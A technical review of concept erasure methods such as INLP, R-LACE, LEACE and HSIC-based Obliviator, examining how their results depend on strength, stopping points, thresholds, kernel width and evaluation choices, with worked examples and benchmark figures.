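# How robust concept erasure in neural networks is to the choice of hyperparameters and thresholds

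## Concept erasure and the constants it depends on

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for removing a chosen concept from a neural network. The concept may be a person's gender, a painter's style or a body of knowledge. After successful erasure, either a classifier can no longer detect the concept in the vectors the network computes, or the network no longer generates it, while everything else works as before.

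Every concept erasure method has constants that someone must set, such as how strongly to intervene, when to intervene, how many directions to remove, and what score counts as "erased". Depending on these settings, the same method may leave the concept easy to detect or remove it along with much other information.

### Representations and the concepts in them

At each layer, a neural network turns its input, such as text or an image, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the input's representation at that layer. BERT, an early language model from Google, represents a piece of text with 768 numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept, such as "a dog" or "the colour red", as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that appears in many contexts.

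In the simplest account of how a representation holds concepts, each concept has its own vector and the representation is the sum of these vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and the sentence "dogs jump" is represented by their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Erasing "dogs" then means subtracting its vector, which leaves [0.6, 1.8], the vector for "jump".

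Real networks fit this account only some of the time. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. One example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple classifiers using only this network's internal vectors were right 62–75% of the time when the concept was defined as black versus white stones, and 99% of the time when it was defined as the player's own stones versus the opponent's. Some language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Anyone who erases a concept therefore has to choose the layer, examples and definition before setting any constants, and a value that works for one combination may not work for another.

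### Why people erase concepts, and where

Fairness was the original motive for concept erasure. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied how classifiers predict a person's occupation from a biography, a task used in online recruiting. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The classifiers' success differed between men and women, and the differences followed the existing gender balance of each occupation. Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "Mr" narrowed the gaps without closing them. The correlation between gap and gender balance fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74, depending on how the researchers represented the text. Clues to gender remain throughout the text after these deletions, which is a reason to erase gender from the representation instead of deleting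 words. Even then, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) warn in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that erasure does not guarantee fairness, because the concept can be entangled with content that the task needs.

Researchers also erase concepts to find out whether a network uses them at all. If a classifier can predict gender from a layer's activations, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues mention amnesic probing as an attempt at a causal test, in which researchers erase the concept and see whether the network's behaviour changes. The test is unreliable if the erasure is too weak, because the network can go on using what remains, or too strong, because the behaviour then changes for unrelated reasons.

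The third motive is to keep generators from producing certain content, such as harmful images, the likeness of a real person or dangerous knowledge.

These motives lead to three settings. The first is frozen text representations, where erasure transforms the vectors a language model produces and leaves the model unchanged. The second is the image generator, usually a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in steps, guided by a text prompt. Erasure changes the model's weights or the guidance. The third is the language model itself. Researchers edit the weights that hold some knowledge, or they intervene while the model runs, replacing a representation h with h + αv, where v is a vector for the concept or behaviour and the steering coefficient α sets the size of the change. Barez and colleagues point out that a language model can hold the same information in many places, so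 even a component with a strong effect may account for only a small part of the mechanism. The choice of layer is therefore another constant that erasure depends on.

### Measuring an erasure

The biographies from *Bias in Bios* are a standard benchmark for concept erasure, where the aim is to remove gender from the representations while keeping profession. In the version that recent studies use, 53.7% of the biographies describe men, and about 30% describe professors, the largest profession.

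A probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept from the representation. Its accuracy should be compared with the chance level, which is the share of the largest class. For gender, a probe that always predicts "male" is right 53.7% of the time, so that is the target after erasure, rather than 50%. Leakage is how much of the concept a probe can still predict after erasure. Retention is how much other information remains, measured here by the accuracy of a second probe that predicts profession.

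Evaluators normally train a new probe after erasure, called a refit probe, because the old one can fail even if the information has only moved. A single probe can also miss information that another finds. In one experiment in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that small neural networks performed at chance on the erased vectors, while a support vector machine, another type of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. They therefore count the highest accuracy of any probe as the leakage. Some erasure methods aim only at linear guardedness, meaning that no linear probe beats a constant guess.

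Simai and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies. Their method trains a small network to produce new vectors and penalises any statistical dependence between those vectors and gender. Its constants include the independence weight, which sets the size of the penalty, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. The results below are for a weight of 5.

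| | Gender accuracy | Points above chance | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | at least 99.4% | at least 45.7 | 80.53% |
| After 200 epochs | 60.36% | 6.7 | 76.32% |
| After 500 epochs | 54.67% | 1.0 | 72.29% |

Removing the first 39 points of gender accuracy lowered profession accuracy by about 4.2 points. Removing the next 5.7 points lowered it by another 4.0, more than six times as much per point. So when to stop matters most once the concept is almost gone.

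A trade-off curve plots leakage against retention, with one point for each value of a constant. Simai and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four independence weights between 0.1 and 5, while Akbari and colleagues took measurements after every iteration of a single erasure. A better curve runs closer to the corner where gender can be predicted only at chance and profession can be predicted as well as before erasure.

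No method can preserve all profession information on this dataset and also reduce gender leakage to chance, because the two are correlated. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis, reports that occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy. But this correlation is probably not the main reason for the losses that most methods show. When Akbari and colleagues erased gender from the representations of a larger model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, using a method that had access to the profession labels, leakage fell to chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off largely reflects what a given model has learned, and need not reflect a real-world link. The choice of method and its constants could therefore still affect the results considerably.

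### Four kinds of constant

**Strength** sets the size of the change. In the two-number example, it is the multiple of the "dogs" vector subtracted from [2.6, 1.5]. A multiple of 1 leaves exactly "jump". A multiple of 0.5 leaves [1.6, 1.65], which still contains half of "dogs". A multiple of 2 overshoots to [−1.4, 2.1].

Image generators show the same pattern. In *OrthoEraser* (2026), harmful content leaked through when the scaling factor was below 3, erasure became complete at 3, and higher values made the images drift from their intended meaning. Stronger erasure does not always harm the content to be kept, though. In an experiment on 100 celebrities in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), raising the erasure weight from 600 to 900 cut recognition of the erased faces from 7.70% to 3.44% and slightly improved recognition of the kept faces, from 93.48% to 94.42%. At a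 weight of 1,000, recognition fell to 2.85% for the erased faces and 93.25% for the kept faces. At 1,200, it fell to 2.03% for the erased faces and dropped clearly for the kept faces, to 89.73%.

The right value also depends on the concept. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes a parameter that protects other content at small values and erases more at larger ones. At 0.05 and 0.10, the pictures matched the prompt "Bruce Lee" almost as well as before the edit, with similarity scores near 30. At 0.20, the score fell to 17.19. The larger values made more of a difference for Melania Trump, whose face overlaps more with the faces that the method protects.

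**Extent** covers how many directions a method removes, how many iterations it runs and how many layers it changes. Akbari and colleagues repeat their procedure until the probes come close to chance. On frozen BERT representations, without profession labels, erasure took about 483 seconds, of which about 324 were spent reducing gender accuracy from 60% to chance. Stopping at 60% would save about two thirds of the time but leave gender accuracy about six points above chance. The method also has a constant, called a threshold, that sets how many directions pass to the next iteration and is normally 10⁻⁴ for the biographies. Despite its name, it is a constant of extent because it determines how much to keep, not whether to act.

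A gated method scores how strongly a concept is present and intervenes only if the score exceeds the **gate threshold**. Suppose the score is the dot product of the representation and the "dogs" vector, and "dogs jump" scores 4.75 while "jump" scores 0.66. With a threshold of 2, the method subtracts "dogs" only from "dogs jump". With a threshold of 0.5, it would also subtract "dogs" from "jump", changing [0.6, 1.8] to [−1.4, 2.1]. With a threshold of 5, it would leave both unchanged.

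**Detector cut-offs**, which the evaluator sets, determine whether a concept counts as erased but don't change the network. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on ten objects and three art styles. They scored the pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and with classifiers that recognise the object or style. Gradient ascent, which trains the generator to make the concept less likely, had an average CLIP score of 24.3. UCE, which rewrites some of the weights in a single calculation, had 22.4. With a CLIP cut-off of 23, gradient ascent would fail and UCE would pass. But gradient ascent did better on the classifier test, where the concept was recognised in 0.6% of its pictures, compared with 4.4% for UCE.

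### What "robust" can mean

An erasure is robust to its constants if it still works when they are set differently. Researchers test this with a sweep, a set of runs that differ only in the constant under study. The sweep gives an operating range, the interval over which stated standards of erasure and retention both hold. That range depends on the standards as much as on the method. If gender accuracy must be within two points of chance and profession accuracy at least 70%, the biography example passes at 500 epochs and fails at 200. It passes at both if the gender limit is relaxed to seven points above chance.

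Even with identical constants, training runs with different random seeds give somewhat different results, and this variation can hide the effect of a constant or be mistaken for one. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration with five seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off, both for their own method and for the competing methods they ran. Akbari and colleagues reported the lowest curve from their repeated runs. The two groups' published curves are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same biographies.

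People also call an erasure robust when nobody can bring the concept back, and many methods do badly by that standard. Lu and colleagues found that after erasure with UCE, classifiers recognised the concept in 4.4% of pictures from ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% after a search for inputs that revived it. For STEREO, which includes such searches in its training, the figure rose only from zero to 6.3%. But STEREO did more damage to unrelated concepts, which classifiers recognised 52.8% of the time, against 75.0% for UCE. Recovery is a separate question from sensitivity to constants, but it affects how to read a sweep over them. A sweep that measures leakage only with ordinary prompts can show a wide operating range even when the concept is still in the model.

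## Linear erasure: directions removed, stopping points and partial strength

Linear erasure methods delete directions from a representation until linear probes can no longer predict the concept. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation vector by a weight and adds up the results, which amounts to measuring how far the vector extends in one direction. To delete a direction v of length 1, one subtracts (v·x)v from each representation x, which leaves x with no component along v.

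The main methods differ in how they find the directions to remove. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) and R-LACE, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 and 2022 respectively, require the user to choose how many directions to remove. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) calculates this number with a formula, but the formula has its own settings.

### INLP and when to stop

INLP trains a linear probe to predict the concept, deletes the probe's direction from every vector, then repeats both steps on the changed vectors with a new probe. If the concept has many classes, the probe has one direction per class, so a single round can delete many directions. The user either fixes the number of rounds in advance or sets a stopping rule, such as stopping once a new probe's accuracy is close to chance.

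*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each vector has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the concept z is either +1 or −1. The first number is independent of z, and the second is x₁ + z. The four equally common vectors are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) for z = +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) for z = −1.

A probe can recover z exactly by computing x₂ − x₁, so INLP's first round deletes the direction (−1, 1). This replaces both numbers in each vector with their average, which is 1.5 or −0.5 for z = +1 and 0.5 or −1.5 for z = −1. The class means still differ (0.5 and −0.5). A second round deletes the only remaining direction and turns every vector into (0, 0), which destroys x₁ as well.

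A stopping rule based on accuracy would end the process too early here. After the first round, a logistic regression, the usual linear probe, puts its boundary at 0 and classifies two of the four vectors correctly, which is chance. But a boundary at 1 would classify three correctly. The logistic regression's training loss is also still lower than that of a constant guess, so a rule based on loss would continue to the second round.

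### R-LACE and how many directions to delete

R-LACE fixes the number of directions to delete, called the rank, before training. It then trains a linear probe and a projection of that rank in a minimax game, adjusting the probe to reduce its loss and the projection to increase that loss. Ideally, training ends with the projection that makes the best linear probe's loss as high as possible. If the rank is too low, some of the concept remains, and if it is too high, the projection deletes more than it needs to. In the four-vector example, the best rank-1 projection deletes x₂ and keeps x₁, while a rank-2 projection leaves nothing.

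Belrose and colleagues compared INLP, R-LACE and LEACE by erasing gender from BERT's representations of the biographies. They ran INLP and R-LACE at eight ranks from 1 to 100. R-LACE came close to chance accuracy with a small change to the vectors, but INLP did not. LEACE reached chance accuracy by deleting a single direction, and was about a hundred times faster.

### The LEACE formula

LEACE needs three statistics from a labelled sample: the mean μ of the representations, their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers in a representation vary together, and their cross-covariance Σxz with the concept labels. The formula is

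r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

W, the inverse square root of Σ, whitens the data (rescales them to vary equally in every direction), and W⁺ undoes this. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened data correlate with the concept. LEACE therefore centres and whitens x, keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from x.

With two classes, the LEACE formula is close to a single round of INLP. Let δ be the gap between the class means and w = Σ⁻¹δ the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE and INLP with this probe both measure how far x extends along w. INLP then subtracts along w, while LEACE subtracts along δ and so closes the gap in one step. In the example, w is (−1, 1) and δ is (0, 2), and LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁).

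| Method | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Class means equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | the average of x₁ and x₂, twice | 0.5 | no |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | yes |
| R-LACE, rank 1 (ideal result) | (x₁, 0) | 2 | yes |
| LEACE | (x₁, x₁) | 1 | yes |

The last two rows use the projections and distances that Belrose and colleagues give, and the INLP rows follow from the same arithmetic.

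If a concept has zero cross-covariance with the representation, no linear probe can predict it better than a constant guess under a convex loss such as the logistic loss. This property is called linear guardedness. The covariance between one number in the representation and membership of a class equals the share of that class multiplied by the difference between the class's mean and the overall mean. If all these covariances are zero, every class has the same mean vector, so a linear probe's average output is the same for every class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the average output. Replacing all the probe's outputs with their common average, which is a constant guess, therefore never increases the loss. Belrose and colleagues also prove that linear guardedness requires zero cross-covariance, and show that LEACE makes the smallest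 mean squared change of any affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that achieves it.

Accuracy isn't a convex loss, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. Suppose every vector in one class is 0 and the vectors in the other are −1 or 1 equally often. The means are equal, and a logistic regression would learn a weight of zero, but a boundary at 0.5 would still classify three quarters of the vectors correctly.

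On the biographies, erasing gender with LEACE lowered the accuracy of an already trained profession classifier only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also widened the gap to 0.158. Someone who erases gender for fairness therefore also has to decide whether to retrain the classifier.

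### Settings inside the formula

In LEACE, the definition of the concept determines the rank, so users don't set it themselves. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) explains that LEACE deletes at most one direction fewer than there are classes, or one direction per score if the concept is a set of continuous scores. The paper's experiments include a version of LEACE that replaces labels with clusters of similar documents, so the chosen number of clusters limits how many directions are removed.

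LEACE also removes correlations regardless of their strength. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the "concept" is an entire second embedding and the cross-covariance matrix is invertible. Exact LEACE then maps every vector to zero, even if the covariances are tiny. For learned embeddings, the paper uses a regularised variant instead.

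Another setting is how the covariance is estimated. With few examples the estimate is noisy, and inverting it magnifies the errors. Shrinkage reduces this problem by mixing the estimated matrix with a simpler one in which all directions have equal variance. Nora Belrose (2023) wrote in the GitHub discussion *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation* that the released LEACE code uses shrinkage, and later in the thread that she had switched it to a different formula. The newer formula calculates the weight of the simpler matrix from the data, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. For two uncorrelated features with variances of 3 and 1, the weight is 8 divided by the number of examples. With 100 examples the weight is 0.08, and the variances become 2.92 and 1.08. A comment in the code describes the simpler matrix as "a free parameter".

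Shrinkage cannot cause linear leakage on the data used for fitting. The formula reduces Σxz to zero for any invertible W, so a poor estimate of Σ only makes the change to the vectors larger than necessary. Numerical cut-offs on singular values or eigenvalues are riskier. These values measure how much the data vary in a direction or correlate with the concept there. Implementations discard very small ones because rounding errors can dominate them, but any part of the class gap in a discarded direction stays in the representation. The implementation in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) discards eigenvalues of the covariance matrix below 10⁻¹⁰ times the largest, then checks that the remaining covariance with the concept is below 10⁻⁸. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) fixes the shrinkage weight at 0.005 and ignores singular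 values of 10⁻⁶ or less.

A leakage check on the fitting data is weak evidence of erasure on new data. The example in EleutherAI's guide to its released code, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, trains a logistic regression on the same 2,048 vectors used for fitting and checks that its weights are below 10⁻⁴. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity photographs, for 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to erase. They measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the attribute scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 every time on the fitting data, but averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs, depending on the model. The squared gap that remains between the class means on new data is roughly proportional to the number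 of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples, so the size of the fitting sample also affects leakage.

LEACE can also make some vectors longer, because its projection is not orthogonal. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE alone would increase the total variance, using just enough of the orthogonal projection to keep the variance unchanged. Any blend of the two still removes the class gap, because both maps remove it.

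How much the covariance estimate matters depends on what uses the vectors afterwards. A new linear probe without regularisation can make the same predictions from (x₁, 0) as from (x₁, x₁). He and colleagues saw this when they compared LEACE with SPLINCE, a variant designed to preserve the representation's covariance with the task. Both methods remove the same direction, and retrained linear classifiers scored within 0.009 of each other. A network trained on the original vectors cannot adapt in this way, so the size of the change to the vectors matters more.

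### Removing only part of a direction

It might seem possible to erase more gently by subtracting only a fraction a of a vector's extent along the concept direction:

x′ = x − a(v·x)v

Partial erasure with strength a multiplies a representation's component along the erased direction v by 1 − a and leaves everything else unchanged. Unless a is exactly 1, dividing that component by 1 − a restores the original. A refit probe can do this by increasing its weight along v, by a factor of ten at a = 0.9. Without regularisation, the probe loses no accuracy until a reaches 1.

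Suppose two equally common classes differ only along v, where both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 0 and 2. The best boundary is at 1, and it classifies 84.1% of vectors correctly. Erasure at a = 0.9 shrinks the means to 0 and 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.1. The classes overlap exactly as much as before, so a refit probe with its boundary at 0.1 is still 84.1% accurate. A probe fitted before erasure still has its boundary at 1, so it assigns nearly every vector to the first class and is right half the time.

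If the labels are known, it is possible to move the class means together without shrinking the spread. EleutherAI, the research group that released LEACE, describes this method, called Oracle LEACE, in a blog post. For two classes it computes

x′ = x + (p − z)δ

where z is now 0 or 1, p is the share of class 1 and δ is the gap between the class means. With balanced classes, each class moves half the gap towards the other. Moving them by only a fraction a of that distance leaves a gap of 2(1 − a) in the example, while the standard deviation stays at 1. A refit probe's accuracy is then Φ(|1 − a|), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

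| Fraction a | Projection, kept probe | Projection, refit probe | Label-based shift, refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 73.9% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.9 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 48.9% | 84.1% | 69.1% |

The figures in this table are derived from the stated distributions, not measured in experiments. If a refit probe must score within two points of chance, the label-based shift meets that standard at strengths from about 0.95 to 1.05. Partial projection meets it only at a strength of exactly 1, as does applying a fraction of LEACE's correction, because both are reversible at any other strength. If a published sweep over a partial projection shows leakage falling smoothly, the evaluators probably kept an old probe or penalised large weights in the new one. A smooth change in a frozen network's behaviour is less surprising,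 since the later layers, like a kept probe, do not adjust to the smaller values.

Oracle LEACE's edit depends on the true label, so it can add information about the concept that nonlinear classifiers can use. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the edited vectors often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the originals. EleutherAI therefore recommends ordinary LEACE for training new networks, because it uses only the original vector and cannot add such information.

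### The cost of deleting too many directions

Amnesic probing is Yanai Elazar and colleagues' test of whether a model uses a concept. Too many rounds of INLP can damage the representation so much that the test's results become hard to interpret.

Belrose and colleagues repeated such an experiment in BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb. They erased the tags from one layer at a time and measured how well BERT then predicted words. They ran INLP for 20 rounds, which deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one would. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. With INLP, erasure affected word prediction most at layer 6, while with LEACE the effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11.

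Researchers often delete a similar number of random directions as a control, to separate the effect of losing the concept from the effect of losing any directions. The control in this experiment deleted 18, which is close to LEACE's 17 but far fewer than INLP's 360. Deleting 18 random directions out of 768 removes about 2% of a vector's squared length on average, while deleting 360 removes about 47%. Without a control that deletes about 360 directions, it is unclear how much of the effect at layer 6 comes from losing information about parts of speech.

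A typo can also make a control misleading. In the original version of the paper, one of the researchers typed BERT's normal accuracy as 0.892 instead of 0.928, so BERT seemed to predict words better after random deletion.

Erasure can do substantial damage even when it deletes the right number of directions. Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several larger language models and measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text. They compared LEACE with SAL, which deletes the same number of directions but does not adjust for correlations between features.

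| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Deleting random directions had almost no effect, so the number of directions removed does not by itself explain the increases. Using SAL alone would have made parts of speech seem much more important than LEACE did. Even LEACE may overstate their importance for some models. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, which suggests that the intervention disrupted more than the use of grammar.

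### Erased overall but not within each task class

Linear guardedness applies to the data as a whole, so a guarded concept can still be detectable among examples that share a task label, such as people in the same profession. He et al. call this conditional leakage. They prove that when a two-class concept is associated with a two-class task, making the concept undetectable to linear probes both overall and within each task class also removes the linear signal for the task.

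Their main example is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In a dataset of 19,237 X-rays, about 88% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. A score that averages 1 for images with pneumothorax and 0 for the others, regardless of tubes, would have a mean of 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Linear guardedness requires these means to be equal. To separate the diagnoses equally well in both groups, the score must therefore be 0.77 lower for images with a tube than for images with the same diagnosis but no tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use this difference to infer whether the patient has a tube. The difference also makes pneumothorax harder to detect in patients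 who have already received treatment.

In the experiment, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data after LEACE. On new images, a logistic regression that was also given the diagnosis reached an AUROC of 0.606 among images with the same diagnosis, down from 0.822 before erasure. When He and colleagues also allowed nonlinear classifiers, the AUROC was 0.771. Erasure also reduced the AUROC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. Sampling error does not explain all of the linear leakage, because the logistic regression still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups when they fitted LEACE on the same vectors that the hospital would release.

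He and colleagues propose closing the gap between class means within each task class instead, which requires removing at most two directions. On the X-rays, this restored the linear pneumothorax classifier to 0.865 and left conditional leakage to the logistic regression at about the same level, 0.624. But it leaves the overall association between tubes and pneumothorax in place, and the best classifier without access to the diagnosis identified tubes with an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.804 after ordinary LEACE. The advantage also depends on a strong association. Across the 85 pairs of celebrity attributes, most of them weakly associated, the reduction in task damage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

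*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) addresses the overlap by separating the concept from the task before erasing it. This raised accuracy for the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage.

In the biographies, too, a gender probe at chance over the whole dataset doesn't show that gender is undetectable among, say, the nurses.

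### When the network changes after fitting

LEACE's guarantee holds for the vectors used to fit it, so changing those vectors can bring the concept back. This can happen even in a frozen model, because erasing a concept at one layer changes the inputs to the next. So when Belrose and colleagues erased a concept at every layer, they fitted LEACE to the first layer, applied it, computed the second layer from the erased vectors, and repeated the process for each later layer.

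Erasure is harder in a network that is still training. Suppose a projection removes the gap between two classes, and further training then rotates the gap by an angle θ. The same projection now leaves a fraction sin θ of the gap. If the classes are two standard deviations apart and vary equally in all directions, a refit probe's accuracy rises from 50% to Φ(sin θ), which is 56.9% after a rotation of 10 degrees and 69.1% after 30. These figures also come from a derivation, and real training could change the vectors in other ways.

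Eid and colleagues try to prevent this by refitting LEACE during training. Their system compresses images for transmission over a noisy channel and tries to hide a sensitive attribute from the recipient. In one task, the system had to hide a celebrity's sex while recognising whether they were smiling. The protected phase of training lasted 28 epochs, and they refitted LEACE every five epochs, separately for smiling and non-smiling faces. This interval is a hyperparameter. Refitting too rarely could let the concept return between fits, while refitting often takes more computation and keeps changing the vectors that the rest of the network learns from.

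Eid and colleagues tested only one value of this interval, so the results do not show how sensitive the method is to it. They also did not test a projection fitted early in training and then left unchanged, so the claim that it fails rests on argument alone. They did compare refitting with a single fit after training. Refitting gave much higher accuracy on smiling (86.3% against 60.7%) but slightly more linear leakage, as probes identified sex correctly 53.8% of the time against 50.2%.

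Other tests by Eid and colleagues make it doubtful that LEACE was responsible for the low leakage. With every privacy term switched off, a nonlinear classifier predicted sex with 55.3% accuracy, the same as with the full system. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on the two versions without LEACE (51.9% and 52.2%) than on the two with it (52.6% and 54.1%). When they varied the weight of one privacy penalty from 0.05 to 1.0, the nonlinear classifier's accuracy changed by only 0.7 points, which they took as evidence that the system is insensitive to the weight. But removing all the privacy terms made no difference to it either, so the accuracy may have barely changed because the penalty has little effect.

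## Nonlinear erasure: the independence weight, kernel width and training length

Linear erasure gives every class the same mean vector, but the classes can still differ in other ways. In the earlier example, one class is always 0 and the other is −1 or 1 equally often, so both means are 0. A classifier that squares the number can still tell the classes apart without error, because it gets 0 for one class and 1 for the other.

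The same happens with real representations. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of the biographies. A small neural network still predicted gender with 98.6% accuracy, down from 99.4%. Later layers can also make the concept linearly detectable again. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an experiment that used LEACE to erase an image's background from layer 9 of DINOv2, an image model from Meta. At that layer, a refit linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.59, while a nonlinear probe's stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. The classes still had different covariances, and a layer that can multiply its inputs together turns that difference into a difference in means.

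Nonlinear erasure methods try to remove every difference between the classes' distributions. According to Akbari and colleagues, finding a nonlinear counterpart to LEACE, a closed-form method with a guarantee, is an open problem. For now, researchers train a network or a projection to reduce a measure of dependence. The result depends on how they calculate this measure, how heavily they weight it and how long they train.

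### HSIC and the kernel width

One simple idea is to compute extra features, such as squares, and apply linear erasure to those. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against classifiers that are linear in the chosen features. They and Simai and colleagues instead use the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which compares the similarity of vectors that share a label with the similarity of vectors that don't. The estimate from n labelled vectors is

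HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K is an n × n matrix of similarities between the vectors. With the usual Gaussian kernel, two vectors at distance d have a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the kernel width. L has a 1 for each pair with the same label and a 0 for every other pair, and multiplying by H subtracts averages. With two equally common classes, HLH has entries of ½ for same-class pairs and −½ for the rest. The trace multiplies each similarity by the matching entry of HLH and adds up the results.

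If two vectors from one class in the example are 0 and 0, two from the other are −1 and 1, and σ = 1, the similarities sum to 6.27 over same-class pairs and 4.85 over different-class pairs. These sums count both orders of each pair and each vector paired with itself. Half the difference, divided by 4², gives an HSIC of 0.044, even though the class means are equal.

HSIC depends strongly on the kernel width σ. For the same four vectors, it is 0.187 at a width of 0.3, 0.0011 at a width of 3 and 0.000009 at a width of 10. When σ is much larger than the distances between vectors, the similarity of two vectors at distance d is close to 1 − d²/2σ². HSIC then depends almost entirely on the class means, so a very wide kernel has the same weakness as linear erasure.

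If a kernel is so narrow that σ is far smaller than the distance between any two vectors, each vector is similar only to itself. With two balanced classes, the HSIC estimate is then 1/(2n), even for random labels. Kernels that are narrow, but less so, respond to fine differences between the classes but also to chance differences in the sample. With unlimited data, HSIC for a Gaussian kernel of any width is zero exactly when the vectors and labels are independent. The width matters because real samples are finite and training is imperfect.

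Both groups set the kernel width using the median heuristic, based on the median distance between vectors. Simai and colleagues recalculate the width for every batch and never let it fall below 0.05.

With a fixed kernel width, HSIC also depends on the scale of the vectors. Dividing every vector by ten while keeping σ = 1 has the same effect as raising the width to 10, so HSIC in the example would fall from 0.044 to 0.000009 even though nothing had been erased. Both groups normalise the vectors to prevent this. Akbari and colleagues found that normalising each vector worked better than normalising each feature.

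### Obliviator's two steps and their constants

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, repeats two steps. In the first, it trains a small network, the encoder, to turn the current vectors into new ones that minimise

HSIC(Z, S) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, Y)

Z stands for the new vectors, S for the concept, X for the original representations, Xᵢ for the vectors at the start of the round and Y for the task labels. The first term penalises dependence on the concept, and the others reward keeping information. For the biographies, Akbari and colleagues set τ₁ to 0.02, τ₂ to 0.05 and τ₃ to 4. Without profession labels, they drop the last term and raise τ₁ to 0.05 and τ₂ to 0.1.

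The second step looks for functions of Z that correlate strongly with the information to keep but not at all with the concept. Each function's eigenvalue measures how well it does this. Obliviator divides the eigenvalues by the largest one and keeps the functions whose result is above a threshold. The outputs of these functions become the vectors for the next round. The threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁵ for two datasets of tweets and 10⁻⁴ for the biographies, or 10⁻⁵ when the biographies' representations come from DeepSeek or LLaMA. If the relative eigenvalues were 1, 0.01, 0.00006 and 0.00002, thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ would keep two, three and four functions.

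Akbari and colleagues did not sweep the threshold, though it could matter a lot late in the process. In one run on a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, only three functions remained when gender accuracy had fallen to about 60% and profession accuracy was still about 85%. With so few functions, gaining or losing one could noticeably change the result.

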